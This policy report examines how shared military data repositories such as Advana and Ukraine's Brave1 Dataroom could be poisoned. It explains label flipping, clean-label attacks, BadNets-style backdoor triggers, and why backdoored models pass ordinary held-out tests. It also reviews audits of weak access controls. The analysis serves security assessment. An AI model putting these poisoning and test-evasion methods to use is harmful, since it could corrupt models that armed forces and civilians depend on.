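# Shared defense data repositories and the poisoning of military machine learning

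## Shared defense data and how poisoning works

Armed forces record far more drone video, radar returns, repair logs and fuel orders than people can review. For a long time each system kept its own records in its own format. Defense ministries now copy many of these records into common stores, partly so that staff can search them in one place and partly because machine learning depends on them. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. To make a model that recognizes tanks, developers collect thousands of pictures, label each one, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The training program cannot detect false labels or doctored pictures.

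A shared repository is a store of data that several machine-learning programs draw from. Sharing saves each program from collecting and labeling its own examples, but it also means that one alteration can reach all of them. In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) compared such resources to a common well. Lohn had public ones in mind, such as ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled pictures that researchers reuse. Fewer people can access a military repository because it has access controls, but it is hard to establish how many fewer.

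### Three kinds of repository

The largest kind is the enterprise data platform, which collects administrative and operational records from across a ministry. The American example is Advana, short for Advancing Analytics, which the Pentagon built after Congress required a central data repository in 2017. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) According to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), Advana held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) in May 2025, drawn from 437 source systems belonging to at least 55 military and federal organizations. The data arrives through cloud services, file transfers or email, and Advana converts it to a common format and sorts it by business process, such as finance, logistics or readiness.

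Most of this is administrative. *Analytic Tools*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes a tool on the platform that searches policy documents. False records could distort a forecast of how long munitions stocks take to refill, which would be serious but far removed from a weapon's guidance system.

The gap between Advana and target-recognition models may narrow. In a January 9 memorandum, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), the Deputy Secretary of War split Advana into three programs. One of them expands Advana's core data layer into a War Data Platform, meant to give AI applications across the department standardized access to data for warfighting, intelligence and administration. The memorandum covers AI agents and "other applications" in general but does not specifically address training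 target-recognition models on the platform.

A sensor-data store holds raw or lightly processed recordings from cameras, radars and other instruments, usually with the time and place of capture. The data is valuable for its volume, and nobody looks closely at most of it. Developers select the segments they want and then label them.

Such selection and labeling produce a curated training collection, a smaller set of examples chosen, cleaned and labeled for a particular task. One well-documented example is Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. It contains visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones, drawn from material that service members collected, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access and were using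 the platform to train models, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Many of those models go into interceptor drones. A second Ukrainian platform, Avengers Labs, lets domestic and foreign companies train models on millions of annotated frames from combat sorties.

Of the three, the curated collection is the fewest steps from a weapon, because an altered image there goes almost directly into training. In a sensor-data store, the same image must first be selected, and a reviewer may look at it while labeling it. Data also moves between the kinds of repository, so an alteration in a sensor-data store can later appear in a collection whose users have never heard of the store.

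### One image, five points of alteration

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a road, and one frame shows an armored vehicle. The drone radios the frame to a ground station, which sends it to a sensor-data store. Weeks later, a labeling team selects it, draws a box around the vehicle and writes "armored vehicle" beside it. The labeled frame goes into a training set of several thousand frames. A contractor trains a model on the set, and other drones carry copies of the model. Somebody could interfere at five points on this route.

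An adversary can poison training data by changing the scene before it is photographed. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute gave a hypothetical example in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An army that expects surveillance paints red stars on its armored vehicles in peacetime, and the other side's model, trained on the resulting pictures, learns to associate the stars with enemy armor. When war comes, the army removes the stars and the model fails to recognize its vehicles. Worse, the army can paint stars on civilian vehicles to draw fire onto them. The method works only to the extent that the stars dominate the training pictures, since older photographs without them would weaken the association. It requires no computer intrusion, because the collecting side puts the misleading pictures into its own repository.

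*The incoming feed* consists of the radio link, the ground station and the file-transfer system that connect the sensor to the store. Someone who controls any of these can insert fake frames or change real ones in transit. There is a close parallel in civilian industry, where systems that detect cyberattacks on factories often retrain on data from the running plant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining, so that the detector learns to treat a real attack as normal operation.

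An attacker can also tamper with *pipeline code*, the software that cuts video into frames, converts formats, removes duplicates and copies the results from place to place. One edit can alter every image of a certain type, and the person who makes it may never open the repository. NIST counts control over source code as an attacker capability separate from control over data. Ordinary cleaning can also help an attacker, because normalizing and deduplicating data may remove small irregularities that would have revealed the tampering, as Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

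An attack on the *label* is the easiest to understand. Lohn imagines a low-level data collector, secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, who labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". This takes no technical skill, but the picture itself is unchanged, so anyone who looks at it alongside its label will notice the error.

Finally, *system administrators* hand out accounts, restore backups and maintain the logs. Their accounts can often change images, labels and access rights, and may even let the holder rewrite the log that would have shown the change. On Advana, auditors found faulty paperwork for 26 of 29 privileged accounts.

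These positions allow different attacks because they give control over different parts of the data. The army that paints its vehicles controls what the pictures show, but an honest team on the other side still labels them. The corrupt labeler controls only the labels. An intruder with an administrator's account may control both the pictures and the labels.

### What poisoning does to a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. NIST defines it similarly, as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning happens before or during training, unlike evasion, in which the attacker disguises the input to a trained model. The two are easy to confuse. Hershkovitz illustrates hidden triggers with a famous experiment that put stickers on a stop sign, but that was an evasion study,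 because the researchers did not alter the training data.

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. NIST classes this as an availability attack because it leaves the victim without a usable system. In an early example, researchers showed in 2008 that training a spam filter on "spam" messages filled with words from ordinary correspondence made it block legitimate mail. This kind of damage tends to be easy to notice because accuracy and other standard scores drop. An attacker who only mislabels data may also need to poison a large share of it.

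A backdoor is harder to notice because the poisoned behavior appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Tianyu Gu and colleagues first demonstrated one in 2017 with an attack they named BadNets. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. Training reinforces whatever helps the model match its labels, and the patch was the only thing that reliably predicted the label on the altered images, so the model learned to associate the two. It then assigned any later image with the patch to the attackers' chosen class, whatever else the image showed, and classified images without the patch as usual. Hershkovitz gives a naval example, in which a satellite-imagery model marks any ship bearing a certain painted symbol as friendly. Triggers can also be everyday objects, and other researchers have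 used sunglasses and earrings to set off backdoors in face-recognition systems.

Unlike other poisoning, a backdoor requires the attacker to get a trigger in front of the finished model. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. This could be a real obstacle to attacking a logistics forecast, because the attacker must find a way to put the trigger into a stream of internal records. It is hardly an obstacle on a battlefield, where an army can paint the trigger on its own vehicles.

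Targeted poisoning falls between these two. It makes a model fail, without a trigger, on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance.

Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by what the attacker alters. Label flipping leaves the picture unchanged but gives it a wrong label. With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, a label y becomes 1 − y; with more classes, it becomes some other class, chosen at random in the simplest version. Neural networks have little natural resistance to wrong labels. In one experiment that the survey recounts, networks trained on completely random labels still learned to reproduce every label in the training set. Most backdoor attacks, including BadNets, change both the picture and the label.

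Label-preserving attacks, called "clean-label" in the technical literature, alter the pictures but leave every label correct. Lohn's example is a demonstration known as "poison frogs". Researchers made barely visible changes to pictures of frogs, which were still correctly labeled "frog", and a model trained on them mistook planes for frogs. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarizes its content, then classifies the picture based on that list. The researchers adjusted the frog pictures until their lists were close to that of a plane. Training then taught the model to classify similar lists as frogs, including the plane's.

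Label-preserving attacks leave each image correctly labeled, so a reviewer who checks images against their labels will find nothing wrong. These attacks usually need more poisoned examples than label-changing ones, but NIST regards them as the more realistic threat when the attacker can't control the labeling. This applies to anyone who controls only the scene or the feed.

### Counting the poison

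The poison count m is the number of poisoned examples in a training set of n examples, and the poisoning rate is r = m/n. If an attacker alters 300 images in a training set of 10,000, m is 300 and r is 3%. If the attacker adds 300 new images instead, the set grows to 10,300 and r is about 2.9%.

As a repository grows, a fixed number of poisoned images makes up a smaller share of it. The same 300 images are only 0.03% of a collection of one million. If an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, a larger repository is better protected because the attacker must alter more images, but if it depends on the count, size gives no protection. Hershkovitz argues that success depends on the count, citing 2025 experiments in which a few hundred poisoned examples, sometimes less than 0.001% of the total, planted lasting backdoors in language models. Separate experiments are needed to show whether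 this also holds for pictures of vehicles.

Sharing makes it harder to calculate how much poisoned data a program receives, because each program takes its own subset. A team that draws 2,000 images at random from the poisoned set of 10,000 can expect about 60 of the bad ones, a fifth of the original count but the same 3% rate. A team that takes only the thermal images may get all 300 or none. Neither the count nor the rate reflects deletions. If someone quietly removes every picture of one type of launcher, the removal adds no poisoned examples to count, but a model trained on the remaining images will have had no examples of that launcher.

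Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the attacker wants armored vehicles to pass as civilian trucks. If testers show the model 500 pictures of armored vehicles, all with the trigger, and it labels 450 of them "civilian truck," the attack success rate is 90%. Hershkovitz reports that successful attacks often exceed that rate. The rate should be compared with a baseline, because an unpoisoned model also mistakes some armored vehicles for trucks. If it does so on 20 of the same 500 pictures, ordinary error accounts for 4 of the 90 percentage points.

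### Why ordinary tests pass, and why writing matters more than reading

Before fielding a model, developers measure its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. A backdoored model can score very well on this test, because the backdoor causes no errors if none of the test pictures contains the trigger. Zhao and colleagues note that large networks can also memorize odd examples without getting noticeably worse at the rest. According to Hershkovitz, an effective attack keeps accuracy on clean data within about one percentage point of the original.

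Shared repositories can also make backdoors harder to detect, because developers commonly set aside part of the same data as their test set. Companies use the Brave1 Dataroom, for example, for testing and validation as well as training. If an attacker has added a trigger and a false label to 3% of the images in a collection, about 3% of the images in a randomly drawn test set will have them too. A backdoored model gives those images the false label, which the test counts as correct, while a clean model would lose points on them. Test data from an independent source avoids this problem, but it can reveal a backdoor only if it happens to contain the trigger.

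Poisoning depends on write access, the ability to add, change, relabel or delete data, whether directly or by changing the code that moves it. Someone who can only read a repository can steal its contents, which may be a grave loss for a military, but cannot change the models trained on it. Read access can still make poisoning more effective. NIST notes that knowledge of the training data, even without the power to change it, can be crucial for stronger attacks. A spy who has read the collection knows which vehicles are rare in it, and so where a few false pictures would have the most effect, but someone with write access would still have to insert them.

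More people and systems can write to a repository than its list of user accounts suggests. They also include the contractor who maintains a conversion script, the source system that sends a nightly file nobody opens and, in the case of the painted vehicle, effectively the enemy.

### Three questions, and the evidence for each

How dangerous this makes a repository depends first on who can write to it. Audits provide the most direct evidence, because auditors get access to the systems, count accounts and agreements, and compare them with the rules. However, auditors examine selected controls at a particular time and do not look for poisoned data. Official documents such as orders, program descriptions and contracts show which repositories exist and who is supposed to contribute to them, but the set of people who can contribute may differ considerably.

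Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed it and when. With a good record, an organization that discovers one bad source can find everything that came from it. Government guidance recommends tracking provenance with tools such as digital signatures and tamper-evident ledgers. The guidance shows what security agencies want, but confirming that a working repository has any of these tools requires an audit or a technical document.

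The remaining question is how far contamination would spread to downstream models, meaning models trained on data from a shared repository or built on a model trained on such data. Weapon models matter most here. The best evidence is experimental, because researchers who poison a dataset themselves know m and n exactly and can train as many models on it as they like. They mostly work with small or public datasets, although Dutch researchers have used images of military vehicles. Recorded cases come from outside the laboratory, but they include only poisoning that somebody noticed, and a good backdoor is designed to go unnoticed. Tests of detection methods are also relevant, because poison that a screener catches before training does not spread to any model.

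## What audits show about who can change the data

The best public evidence on who can alter a shared military repository is the Department of War Inspector General's audit of Advana, published on May 7, 2026. The audit examined whether the data arriving in Advana was reliable, but its findings bear on poisoning too, because controls that catch honest mistakes can also slow down a saboteur. The CDAO, which runs Advana, became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Nearly all the evidence predates the change and uses the old name.

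### How the auditors tested Advana

Source systems send data to Advana over connections called interfaces. Interface controls are the automatic or manual steps meant to make the data arrive accurate, complete and on time. A department instruction requires military systems to follow NIST's catalog of security controls for information systems. From July 2024 to November 2025 the auditors assessed 20 controls from the catalog that they considered critical to Advana's interfaces. They used the 2013 edition because a senior department official had allowed Advana to stay on it. The 2020 edition adds eight controls that affect interfaces, so the audit held Advana to a less demanding standard.

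The auditors started with a June 2024 list of 437 source systems and excluded the 50 financial ones, which independent accounting firms check every year, leaving 387. They tested 16 of the 20 controls once for the whole platform. The other four depend partly on the individual source system, so the auditors examined three closely, which were the Safety-Integrated Risk Information System, the Hypori Halo platform and the Global Decision Support System. They chose these based on the number of records, how often people used the data, how often the system sent it and when the connection began. The department redacted the descriptions of all three in the public version.

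Advana passed 15 of the 20 controls, but ten of those required only that an organization establish policy and procedures on some subject, such as risk assessment. Of the other ten, it failed the five that covered managing accounts, agreements between connected systems, checking incoming data, handling errors, and handling and retaining information.

### Agreements, access forms and validation

Under Advana's data sharing agreements, the CDAO verifies that data has arrived complete, monitors the transfers and tells the source system's owner about errors. The owner sends data in the agreed format, marks what is sensitive, and corrects and resends faulty files. The auditors compared the agreements on file with the list of connected systems and asked the CDAO about the gaps. They found that 78 of the 387 systems, or 20%, had no agreement. Advana's playbook required one, but the CDAO did not check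 for it before letting a system connect. The 78 do not include the Global Decision Support System, which connected in November 2021, because it got its agreement in October 2024, during the audit.

If a source system has sent altered records and there is no agreement, investigators have no document that sets out what the data should have looked like, what security it needed and who was responsible for which step. The missing agreement does not itself give anyone write access.

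The CDAO counted 29 privileged users, who can reconfigure an interface or influence what happens to data on its way into Advana. Each should have had a signed form justifying that access, but 26 of the forms were deficient, many in more than one way. Twenty-three were missing a signature from the supervisor, security manager or information owner. Fourteen belonged to contractors whose access had expired according to the form, in at least one case in May 2019. Five supported only ordinary access, and one lacked the supervisor's confirmation that the user needed the data.

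The auditors found that the CDAO could not show from its own files why most of the 26 people held the most powerful accounts on the platform. This does not prove that the 26 should have been locked out, because the auditors did not test whether anyone had extended the contractors' access and accepted that the contractors might still have needed it. They warned that failing to look for expired contractor accounts increases the risk of "data manipulation", the closest they came to discussing poisoning.

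Advana checked ordinary accounts less strictly. It closed them after 180 days without a login, or when the user or a supervisor asked. Someone who had changed jobs could therefore keep an account by logging in every few months, as long as nobody asked to close it.

The auditors also found that the CDAO did not validate all data coming into the platform. Validation checks such things as the length and format of an entry and whether its value is acceptable. The CDAO ran these checks for financial systems, but relied on the owners or users of other systems to request them or write their own. Users of all three systems that the auditors examined had done so, but users of the other 384 may not have.

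This gap in validation is less serious for poisoning than it first appears. A validation check rejects a date in a quantity field, but it accepts a false quantity that has the right format and falls within the permitted range, which is what a careful saboteur would enter. Validation would still catch clumsy tampering and incomplete files.

When a transfer failed, Advana generated an error message, but the owner of the source system received it only if they had signed up for such messages. The sign-up instructions were in an online help section, and CDAO staff did not point owners to them. At least one system's owner was not receiving the messages. A feed could therefore lose records for some time before anyone at the source found out.

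CDAO officials attributed the failures to their belief that NIST's interface requirements did not apply to a system as large and complicated as Advana, and to having too few staff and too much turnover. The auditors replied that the department's instruction has no exceptions.

### The reply: about 10,000 people can manage interfaces

The Deputy Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering replied on the CDAO's behalf. The auditors considered the reply sufficient on two of their 12 recommendations. The CDAO had automated the processing of access forms and revised its access policy to include reviews of ordinary accounts. The other ten recommendations were unresolved when the report came out, and the auditors asked for new comments by June 8.

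The reply to the audit gives the number of people who can manage interfaces in Advana, which matters more for poisoning than any number in the audit. The Deputy Under Secretary explained that most of these interfaces are Python code, which users write and maintain in notebooks (documents that hold code and run it) on Databricks, a commercial data-processing product. The CDAO regards this as ordinary work for builders and developers that needs no privileged account. It therefore saw a practical limit to reviewing everyone who can manage interfaces, because they number "in the low 10,000" rather than the dozen or so that NIST had in mind for a traditional connection.

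Suppose a logistics analyst writes a notebook that copies repair records every night, converts the units and saves the result as a table that three other teams use. An edit to that notebook changes what all three teams see. The source system still holds the correct records, so its owner has no reason to look for a problem. For the purposes of poisoning, the analyst has write access, and about 10,000 people can do this kind of work.

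Probably ten thousand people can change something on Advana, but far fewer can change any particular thing. The platform has about 2,000 data clusters and data zones, and users with a general account don't automatically have access to any of them. They request access through a service desk, and the request may need several approvals, including one from the data steward, who oversees an organization's data on the platform. The Advana team and the cluster owners review access twice a year. The Deputy Under Secretary did not say how many people can alter a typical cluster or how many teams typically depend on one.

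The Deputy Under Secretary disagreed outright with the auditors about validation, writing that checks differ for every connection, so the Advana user who built the connection is responsible for them, and the system owner typically advises on which ones are needed. The auditors summarized this as a claim that system owners must implement the checks, but according to the reply, owners' data stewards set the quality rules and the builders apply them. The CDAO also refused to add a banner warning users that data may be inaccurate or incomplete. The Deputy Under Secretary wrote that every major source system in the department contains such data, and that checking upstream systems is beyond Advana's scope because its purpose is to provide tools for connecting to data. A team that trains a model on Advana data would be wrong to assume that the platform has vetted the data.

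The CDAO also plans to cut the number of data sharing agreements sharply over two years, keeping them only where a source has unusual requirements. This is in line with its policy of getting as close as possible to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose". It intends to remove from its documentation the old statements that an agreement is always necessary.

The Deputy Under Secretary said the access forms were four years old and did not reflect the current process. Some must have been older, given the contractor access that expired in 2019. Their age is a weak defense, since the auditors collected them in April 2025 for people who held privileged access at that time. A better process for new applicants does not fix existing accounts until the holders apply again. The CDAO said that it reviews privileged users every month, and that a new department-wide identity system, due in fiscal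 2026, would help with expired contractor access.

The auditors rejected most of the CDAO's response. They wrote that deleting a requirement from the CDAO's own guidance does not remove the obligation under NIST's rules. The CDAO already keeps agreements with financial systems, and the auditors saw no reason it would not do the same for the other systems. NIST requires an organization to validate all data that crosses its authorization boundary, the edge of what an official has approved as one system. On Advana, the platform's owner is responsible for that validation. Signing up for error messages does not count as automatic notification. The auditors had examined only people with security functions that ordinary users lack, and were not asking for a review of all 10,000 builders.

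Much of the dispute is over what counts as an interface. The auditors said their recommendation to implement NIST's interface controls covered dedicated connections between Advana and its sources, but not temporary or user-controlled ones. The Deputy Under Secretary said most connections to source systems are user-controlled. If both are right, the CDAO could adopt the recommendation completely and it would still not cover most connections to Advana.

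The CDAO's position also depends heavily on data stewards, whom the military services are still appointing. A Marine Corps message to the force in December 2026 designates "associate data officers" to manage the Corps' data domains and appoint stewards (Harper, 2026, *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*).

### What the auditors did not look for

The auditors checked whether controls existed and worked. They did not compare records in Advana with the originals, and they stated that they had not validated the data in the source systems or anything that Advana produced. Their report describes no case of tampering, but they could have found one only by accident, so the report is not evidence either way about whether someone has altered Advana's data.

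The auditors also learned little about whether a malicious change would leave a trace. They tested only one of NIST's controls on logging and accountability, the one that calls for a policy, and Advana passed. They did not establish whether the platform records each edit to a notebook or table, or whether anyone reads the record.

Senior leaders' staff could give the auditors only limited examples of routine use of Advana's non-financial data. The audit concerned business, logistics and readiness records. The labeled image collections that developers use for target recognition have their own contributors, so the weak controls on Advana do not show that those collections have weak controls too.

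### A clean opinion on financial controls

In September 2026, four months after the audit, the Department of War announced that the War Data Platform had received an unmodified, or clean, System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 Type 2 opinion for the period from November 17, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The department described the opinion as assurance of the platform's "system integrity", which readers could easily take to mean more than the examination covers.

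The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *DOD Financial Management* (2025) explains that a SOC 1 examination checks whether an organization that provides a service, such as payroll, has good controls over whatever could affect its customers' financial reporting. A Type 1 examination assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 examination also tests whether they worked over a period, so it is stronger evidence. The customers' auditors can then rely on the result instead of testing the same controls again.

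Some of the controls these examinations test could also make data poisoning harder. GAO found that the problems behind failed opinions at Pentagon service organizations mostly concerned who can access a system, who approves changes to it, whether one person controls too many steps, and whether transactions are processed accurately and completely. One organization had given an employee the power to perform security reviews of their own activity. If the War Data Platform now does well in all these areas, tampering with its financial data has become harder.

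The opinion does not settle the inspector general's complaints. The inspector general excluded the financial systems, which are the ones the accountants care about. The periods also barely overlap, because the inspector general's work ended in November 2025, the month the accountants' period began. The platform may have improved. In January 2026 a senior official confirmed that the examination for fiscal 2025 had ended in an adverse opinion, the kind an auditor issues when problems are serious and widespread, according to DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*. The Deputy Under Secretary's reply to the inspector general cited reviews of privileged users that are part of the yearly SOC 1 testing, so the adverse opinion somewhat weakens that defense. The official would not release the report, which contains sensitive details about the system, so outsiders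 cannot tell whether the accountants found fault with those reviews.

GAO reviewed reports for fiscal years 2020 through 2024 and found that most of the opinions changed at least once. One went from qualified to clean for two years and then back to qualified. GAO also noted that all such examinations are limited because people can make mistakes or deliberately get around a control. Customers are responsible for some controls, and if a customer does not carry out its share, its auditors may be unable to rely on a clean report.

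Since then the Pentagon has made the platform central to its financial audit. The Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department could not modernize all its old systems in two years, so it is copying their data into the platform and validating it there (Vincent 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). Seventy critical systems account for most of the financial data and regularly send it to the platform through Databricks. Staff then use a Palantir product to reconcile the transactions. For the next two years, officials will no longer treat "material weaknesses" (control flaws serious enough to let a major error into the accounts) as a primary measure of progress, though they still intend to fix them in the long run.

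Checking the data directly is a reasonable way to compensate for weak controls, and it can work well in finance because most payments leave a second record in another system. Someone who alters a payment must also alter the matching record, or reconciliation will expose the difference. A photograph of a truck usually has no second record to check against, so an image collection needs stronger controls at the source than the platform's financial data does.

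### More data, shared faster

The inspector general audited the platform shortly before the department changed it. On January 9, 2026, the same day as the order that split Advana, the Secretary of War signed a broader strategy memorandum instructing the military services and other components to deliver catalogs of their data and system interfaces to the CDAO within 30 days (Department of War, 2026). The CDAO may direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal to the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute.

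The Secretary said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that without well-tagged and usable shared data, the Pentagon falls back on poorly structured local datasets. Nobody audits most local datasets, and a central platform at least gives auditors one place to look.

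The mandates explicitly expand only who can read data, but on Advana they will probably also increase the number of people who publish it. A user who gains access to a dataset can easily build a pipeline from it and publish the result. The Deputy Under Secretary described the platform's catalog as a place to find data products that people across the department build and maintain. The third program created by the order that split Advana extends this approach, since the Department of War gave it the task of supporting "self-service integrations" of new AI agents and other applications.

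The waiver power could also cover interface controls. The inspector general based the requirement for them on a department instruction, the type of rule the board might waive if no statute separately requires them. The Secretary's memorandum does not mention interface controls or list the requirements the board should consider first.

By August 2026 the platform was using more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny*. That is about 60% more than the 437 source systems of June 2024, although "data sources" and "source systems" may not mean the same thing. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in June that his office had connected dozens of new feeds in real time during a military operation called Epic Fury, as the combatant command asked for them. It seems unlikely that each feed had an agreement and validation checks before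 it was connected, but Stanley did not say.

Contractors will do much of the work. On June 25 the government awarded Accenture Federal Services, a consulting company, a task order worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform's core. The company is also responsible for cybersecurity and the service desk. If the service desk keeps the role that the Deputy Under Secretary described, contractors will handle requests for access to particular data clusters. At least 14 of the 29 privileged users in the audit were contractors, so the government already depended on them for this sort of access. A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that the award went to many of the people responsible for Advana's failures. The Pentagon answered that the competition had been fair and open and that the contract rewards measurable results.

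Officials also want weapons systems to use the platform's data. In March, Stanley said that the platform should supply authoritative data for warfighting systems, after Advana had come to focus on finance (GovCon Wire, *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO*, 2026). In June, Stanley described a single store of truth, fed quickly from many sources, that many applications and weapons systems could use.

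These plans are for supplying data to systems in use, rather than examples to train them. If a weapons system reads a false location from the platform, it may act on it once, and correcting the record ends the problem. A model trained on false examples keeps the error until someone retrains it, even if the record has been corrected. Stanley's remarks do not establish that anyone will train target-recognition models on the War Data Platform. The CDAO lists the platform separately from the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to fuse sensor data and detect objects in real time. An administrative decision would be enough to let developers train on the War Data Platform's feeds, and the public might not hear about it. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that in November, after the CDAO became the Super Intelligence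 Office and redesigned its website, experts urged the Pentagon to publish the kind of information the office used to provide.

### The Army's warning about a battlefield network

An internal Army memo assesses a prototype of a system closer to combat, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with live data. The Army gave a $100 million contract for the prototype to the drone and software maker Anduril, whose partners include Palantir and Microsoft. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote the memo on September 5, 2025. Chiulli was also the authorizing official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept a system's security risks.

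BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes Chiulli's conclusion that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorized user could access all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what users did. The network also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment. Chiulli thought the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the memo also described a rush to add capabilities without oversight.

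NGC2 is a live command network, not a store of training data, so the memo is only indirect evidence about poisoning. Its main criticism also concerns who can see data. But the missing log would matter just as much if someone altered the data, because investigators could not trace the change to a person. Altered data could also have immediate consequences, since soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new system's help in a live-fire exercise that Anduril publicized that month.

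The Army and the companies disputed this account. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may well be true, but it would not answer a complaint about how the whole network handled its users. In one respect the memo is stronger evidence than the Advana audit, because an official responsible for the system wrote it for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. However, it describes an early prototype in a single month.

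By August 2026 the Army had a more regular process for checking software. Security teams continuously scan new software, and every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command had also run cyber defense assessments alongside the tests over the previous year. These steps deal with the unassessed applications, but scanning code does nothing about Chiulli's other two complaints. Fixing those would take rules that limit each user to the data he or she needs and a log of what users do. The Army says it has mitigated several of the risks, but outsiders can't tell whether those two are among them without a second assessment as frank as the first.

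Meanwhile, the Army has declared the network's prototype ready for wider use after a division-level test, and it plans to equip all 11 of its divisions at a rate of two or three a year, according to ExecutiveGov.

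## What official documents show about sensor-data stores and labeled image collections

Models that find targets learn from pictures, video and radar, which armed forces collect in stores other than the War Data Platform. The public knows about these stores from contract announcements, program descriptions and officials' statements. Agencies announce the arrangements they intend, and press officers have little reason to mention weak controls when announcing a partnership. Much of the imagery is also classified, so outsiders may see a contract but never the collection.

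The poisoning risk for each store depends on who contributes, labels and trains on its data, and on how anyone checks that data. Checking includes versioning, which means saving each state of a collection so that developers can restore the one from before a bad change.

### Training data and live data

Live data is what a finished model reads. Training data is what shaped the model, so errors in it last until someone retrains.

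Ukraine has both labeled images and live sensor data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames for training, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry used the frames to train a detection system that now reads more than 100,000 drone video streams a month inside DELTA, the country's battlefield management system, and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Forging one of the live streams could mislead the operators watching it, but poisoning the training frames might affect what the system finds in every stream.

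Most of the Avengers frames come from DELTA, the same system whose video the model analyzes. The ministry keeps adding new frames, so one that the model analyzes today may help train its successor. The ministry's announcement does not specify whether the model's detections help to choose or label the new frames. If they do, objects that the model has learned to overlook will seldom enter the collection, and retraining may not fix the problem.

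Backdoor attacks are also easier in a long war, because the same enemy vehicles can display a trigger while being filmed for training data and later to the finished model.

### Maven and the geospatial agency's labels

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US military and intelligence services. It also runs the part of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, that trains computer-vision models to find objects in that imagery. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) reports that the US military has used the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Commanders using the system see live data, but the accuracy of its detections depends on the labels used to train the model.

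Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* describes the pictures as coming from the satellites and aircraft of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An outsider would find it hard to insert a forged image into that supply, but an adversary can still paint or disguise what the satellites photograph.

NGA relies on a contract called Sequoia for labels. In September 2025 it awarded the contract, worth up to $708.3 million over seven years, to a single company, Enabled Intelligence, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The Virginia company had been founded five years earlier. NGA described Sequoia as its largest labeling effort to date and named Maven as one program it would support. When the agency asked for bids, Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million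 Data Labeling Effort* reported that annotators would make the labels by hand.

The contract extends beyond Maven to several programs and directorates inside NGA, and to other parts of the Department of War and the intelligence community, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence secures NGA SEQUOIA contract*. One company's work can therefore enter many training sets even if the agencies keep the sets apart. This gives the government one supplier to inspect and lets programs combine labels made under the same rules. But one corrupt supervisor or altered instruction could affect more than one program.

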